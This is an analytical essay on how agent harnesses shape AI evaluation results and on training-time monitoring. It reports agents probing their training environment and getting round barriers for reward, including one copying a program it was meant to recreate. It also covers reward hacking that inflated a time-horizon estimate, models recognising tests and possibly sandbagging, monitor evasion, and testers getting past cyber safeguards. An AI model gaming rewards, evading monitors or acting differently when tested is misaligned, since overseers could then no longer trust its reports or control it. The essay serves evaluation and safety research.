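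OpenAI found evidence of this in its own training. During a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July incident, agents increasingly probed their environment in ways they weren't supposed to, and training reinforced the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they did this when their intended tools were missing or broken. One agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received a positive reward. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the later behaviour, because it has no otherwise identical model trained without that reinforcement for comparison.

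The barriers can't realistically be removed, because an agent in training already runs real commands on real machines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

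The reward is easier to change. Let $b$ be the chance that an attempt to get round a barrier succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and let $r$ be the reward for stopping and reporting the problem. On an impossible task, training favours stopping only if $r>b$. If the trainer offers $r$ on every task, however, the model will also stop on solvable tasks whenever its chance of honest success is below $r$, much as Composer learned to ask questions when it should have edited. The trainer can avoid this by offering $r$ only on tasks it knows are broken, and it can break some tasks on purpose. This approach helps less with tasks that nobody knows how to solve. In the July incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

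Monitors need different treatment from barriers, because penalising the model for what a monitor catches trains it to evade the monitor. Using a monitor only to stop runs reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because runs with violations the monitor misses still finish and can earn reward. If training has already rewarded a way around a barrier, a developer can repair the barrier and go back to weights saved before the agents found the weakness, but then has to repeat the training done since.

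## What a test of a model in a harness measures

OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the public ChatGPT harness with its system prompt. Both rates are correct, but they describe different agents, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about the model has to decide which harness and system prompt to test it with.

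### One common harness, each model's own, or the best available

Evaluators can run every model in one common harness, run each model in the harness its developer ships, or look for the harness in which a model does best. In the table, $J(\theta,h)$ is again the average score of weights $\theta$ in harness $h$. Models A and B have their own harnesses, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and $g$ is a common harness.

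| Harness | What the test measures | Question it answers | How coupling can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common harness | $J(\theta_A,g)-J(\theta_B,g)$ | Which model does better under these conditions? | Favours a model that trained in $g$ or in something similar |
| Each model's own | $J(\theta_A,h_A)-J(\theta_B,h_B)$ | Which product does better? | Credits the model with familiarity that it may lose elsewhere |
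| Best harness found | The highest $J(\theta,h)$ among those tried | What could a capable user get from this model? | Too low if the search misses a harness that suits the model |

Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks in its own harness and 60% in a neutral one, while model B solves 66% in its own and 64% in the neutral one. A leads by 4 points when each model uses its own harness, but B leads by 4 in the neutral one. If B solved 55% of tasks in A's harness, A would lead by 15 points there. Any of these results could appear under a headline that names only the models.

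OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing a test's set-up according to the claim being tested. To compare models, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. To measure what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. Evaluators call bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and OpenAI regards avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. To test safeguards, evaluators should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could.

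The playbook suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents, which could favour OpenAI because it trains its models in Codex. Before training, Xu and colleagues' small Qwen model solved only a ninth as many problems in Codex as in Pi, so a test in an unfamiliar harness can miss most of what a weak model can do. Larger models probably adapt better. Using several harnesses reduces the bias, but evaluators would need to know which ones each model was trained in, and developers rarely disclose that.

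The playbook leaves open how to choose a harness for misalignment tests. The harness that best helps a model complete tasks may also change which kinds of misconduct appear.

### Scores move less than costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. They kept the sandbox, the 15-minute limit and nearly all of the system prompt the same.

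| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For either model, pass rates differ between harnesses by at most 8 points, or four tasks, while token counts differ by a factor of about 40. Both figures are uncertain. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for Goose against OpenCode on Qwen runs from −12 to +8 points, so the harnesses' true pass rates could differ substantially.

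The token gap may partly reflect differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. A harness normally resends its instructions and the growing history at every turn, and 750 tokens seems too few to include them. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, later found smaller differences in cost when they ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. For the five models with a list price, they calculated the cost of each run from the tokens it used. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. They did not test Goose, so their results can't confirm or rule out the factor of 40, but they suggest that such gaps are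 unusual.

Liu and Han also reran many of the same combinations without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. If a harness scores a few points higher in a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance. By their calculation, a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, and a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

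The choice of harness did make a real difference with some models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not resume an answer that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

Two agents with the same pass rate can also fail differently. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had the same pass rate, but Vats and Golev classified 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 100 runs as ending in a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the other harnesses' 200 runs. A user of OpenHands-SDK would therefore have to check finished work more closely.

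### Why a model's own harness may not suit it best

Training a model in a harness $h$ is meant to raise its score in that harness, so that $J(\theta',h)>J(\theta,h)$. This doesn't guarantee that $J(\theta',h)>J(\theta',g)$ for another harness $g$, because a model that has become very good at using $h$ can still score higher in $g$ if $g$ is a better harness.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has compared its own general harnesses with commercial ones. One of its harnesses is a simple ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, requests advice before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other model calls rate highest. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time.

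In February, METR (2026) reported no significant advantage for the commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples when both ran Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% when both ran GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget in Claude Code barely changed Opus's time horizon.

The transcripts suggest that one reason is that developers build these products for a user who checks in now and then, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, as if a user were present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

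That comparison used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had specialised for Codex, so it provides little evidence about harness-native training. METR's earlier trial of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more relevant, and it also showed no major improvement. But METR estimated that model's time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes, a range so wide that it could hide a substantial difference.

Newer models give similar results. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. With Opus, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on repository tasks but 23.7 points ahead on programming-contest tasks. However, Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the data, and only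 19 of the tasks came from contests. In Liu and Han's larger test, Claude Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in either alternative, with a plausible range of 0 to 4.

There are large exceptions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model reached that score in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard neutral one. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, moving Opus 4.5 into Claude Code nearly doubled its accuracy. Neither result shows that the model's familiarity with the harness caused the gain. OpenAI's harness may be better for long puzzles, since retained reasoning and compaction had already helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

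According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff usually choose a harness for each model using a small development set of tasks. The harness may be Claude Code, Codex or one of METR's own. The model then attempts each task in a separate, larger test set six times. This gives each model a suitable harness and keeps the tasks that guided the choice out of the score, but it would still miss a harness that nobody tried.

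METR warns that this set of tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, after evaluating public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### What a search for a better harness finds

An evaluator can also let software search for the best harness. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started GPT-5.4 in a harness whose only tool ran shell commands. After each round of tasks, one agent analysed the failures and another edited the harness, recording which tasks each edit should fix. The next round tested these predictions, and the system could reverse edits that had failed. Over ten rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% with the model's weights unchanged. The same model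 scored 71.9% in Codex, its developer's own harness.

The gain of 7.3 points equals six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and the team used the same tasks to guide its edits to the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the score with the finished harness rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two problems in 500, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens. Other companies' models gained 5.1 to 10.1 points from the same harness, but on the original benchmark.

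The search can easily overfit the test instead of improving the agent. In a post also titled *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Liu recalls an early version that used only 30 tasks. Its harness filled up with hints for particular problems, including one for computing Fibonacci numbers. Using all 89 tasks reduced the overfitting.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same computing budget would improve results more if spent on something other than the search. They gave each method five rounds or attempts on a corrected version of the benchmark and averaged the results over three models. Their version of the search was shorter and left out one component.

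| Method | Without the tasks' tests | With the tasks' tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| One attempt in the evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Best of five attempts in the starting harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |

Because the tests were available, the last method could keep any attempt that passed, which gave it a large advantage. Attackers often have the same advantage, because they can see whether an intrusion worked. For such tasks, an evaluator with a limited budget should usually run more attempts before redesigning the harness. But on the long, unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness for each game did 80% better than revising the attempts in a fixed harness.

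### When a dangerous ability looks absent

A badly fitting harness lowers a model's ranking by a few places in a product comparison, but in a test for a dangerous ability it can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model lacks that ability.

TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* describes a study in which the security company Lasso built an automated attacker and varied only its model and harness. Lasso ran five models in each of two harnesses, deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each of the ten model-harness pairs made 100 attacks on simulated applications. Averaged over the models, the two harnesses looked almost identical.

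Kimi K2.6's results differed greatly between the two harnesses. In deepagents, it kept up an attack for 14.3 turns on average and succeeded 22 times. In Anthropic's harness, it stopped after an average of 1.0 turn and succeeded once. Lasso traced the difference to the layer that translates between the harness's message format and other companies' models. If every attempt had the average chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1-0.78^{10}$, or about 92%, in deepagents and $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, in Anthropic's harness. An evaluator who used only Anthropic's harness could have concluded that the model was nearly harmless.

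An average of one turn suggests that the connection has failed, and reading a few transcripts should reveal it. Harness-native training may cause subtler failures. For instance, a model that learned to rely on compaction may work normally for an hour in a harness without it and then lose track. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long cyber exercises when the harness compacted its history, so a test without compaction would have understated its ability. A small token budget can also understate ability. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance on its cyber exercises improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so even the higher scores are lower bounds on ability.

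A low success rate may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. An attacker who pays $c$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $p$ pays $c/p$ per success on average. At $50 an attempt and a success rate of 2%, each success costs an average of $2,500.

Tests can also overstate an ability. Lasso's attackers claimed 303 successes, but 155 of those were false, and they missed 30 real ones. A Lasso engineer said that the attackers' own grading would have put the success rate at about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. The counts match those percentages only if they cover about 720 of the 1,000 attacks, so the rate for the whole study is unclear. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 once reviewers stopped counting solutions that relied on reward hacking.

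Tests of safeguards also need to give the attacker a strong harness. Expert testers at the UK institute used a custom harness to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. A test that used only plain prompts would support a much narrower claim about the safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Even in a well-chosen harness, a test result is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and then try tricks to earn more reward. This observation comes from training, and Cassano gave no count or comparison to support it.

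OpenAI describes a more controlled comparison that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, made with GPT-5.5. In one condition, the model had reason to think that a high score might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control versions. It still answered correctly, so Apollo found little evidence that it was underperforming on purpose.

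Correct answers in this test do not guarantee that recognition is harmless in others. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs when it believes the work is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test 52% of the time, the evaluator will measure

$$0.52\times1\%+0.48\times10\%\approx5.3\%,$$

about half the rate in real use. Apollo could estimate recognition only because the model wrote its suspicion down. A model that reasons more without writing would leave less evidence, and its 0% would mean less.

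A harness can help a model detect that it is being tested. To run Claude Code and Codex on its own system, METR added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. This is sensible for a long test, but a model that had practised in the ordinary product might detect the difference. Models do not always recognise a test, though, and GPT-5 kept talking to an absent user in the same tests.

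Using the production harness removes some of these clues but may add others. If a model learned to exploit faulty graders while training in that harness, the familiar layout could prompt it to look for a faulty grader again. Apollo's comparison changed the stakes but not the harness, so it can't show how much the harness contributes. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the same tasks in the production harness and in a typical test harness, then comparing its behaviour and how often it mentions being tested.

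### What a result covers after an update

A safety test measures $A(\theta,h)$, the share of harmful requests that a model with weights $\theta$ carries out in harness $h$. After an update to either, the old figure is only a prediction of the new agent's share. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, and Cursor can replace Composer's weights every five hours.

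Many of these updates may change little. Another study that Liu and Han cite found no significant gain in score over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, although token use nearly doubled. In Liu and Han's own tests, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result when run in a year-old release of Claude Code. But these results measure useful work, and safety can differ much more between harnesses, as it did for GPT-5.6-Sol between Codex and Claude Code.

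Running a full set of 445 tasks after each of Cursor's roughly 34 possible updates a week would take about 15,000 runs a week, and would still reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. A developer could run a small set of critical tests at every update and the full set less often. Results from tests of enforced limits stay valid when only the model's weights change, but the tests need repeating when the program that enforces them, or anything it depends on, changes.

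Changes to the test itself also make results harder to compare. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, it re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed substantial changes to the harness. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

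The main laws on frontier AI regulate models and their developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, and requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version, so extensive training inside a harness could trigger a report. But neither law includes the harness in its definition, so a developer that replaced the harness and kept the weights could argue that the model had not changed, even if the agent had become less safe.

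The commitments in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also apply to models, but its evaluation rules include the surrounding system in the test. Elicitation should match what realistic misusers could achieve and how people are expected to use the model, including an equivalent harness and tools.

### What a report has to state

In its playbook, OpenAI asks that reports state the claim, the kind of tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The system includes the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools and the safeguards. The checks cover reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. Leaked answers are a practical problem. When Liu and Han's agents had web access in early runs, the agents fetched the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, and the researchers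 discarded those runs.

When a model was trained in a harness, a report of its test results should give the exact checkpoint and the version of the test harness, and say whether the model was trained in that harness or a similar one. Outside evaluators can learn where the model was trained only from the developer. Repeating the test with nothing changed would show how much of a difference between results is noise, and running it in a second harness would show how much the result depends on the first.

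An invented result with this information might read: "We tested what checkpoint 0412 can do in cyber attacks, using version 1.9 of the developer's harness, with compaction on, safeguards off and no internet access. The developer says it trained the checkpoint in this harness. With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the checkpoint solved 41 of 120 tasks, and 44 in a rerun. Scores were still rising at that budget. These totals exclude five solutions that exploited the scorer. Three attempts ended in refusals. The checkpoint solved 35 tasks in a neutral harness, which we chose using separate tasks. In 12% of runs, it mentioned being tested in its reasoning." A reader can tell that the checkpoint can probably do more than this, and that the result does not cover the version with safeguards on or the next checkpoint.
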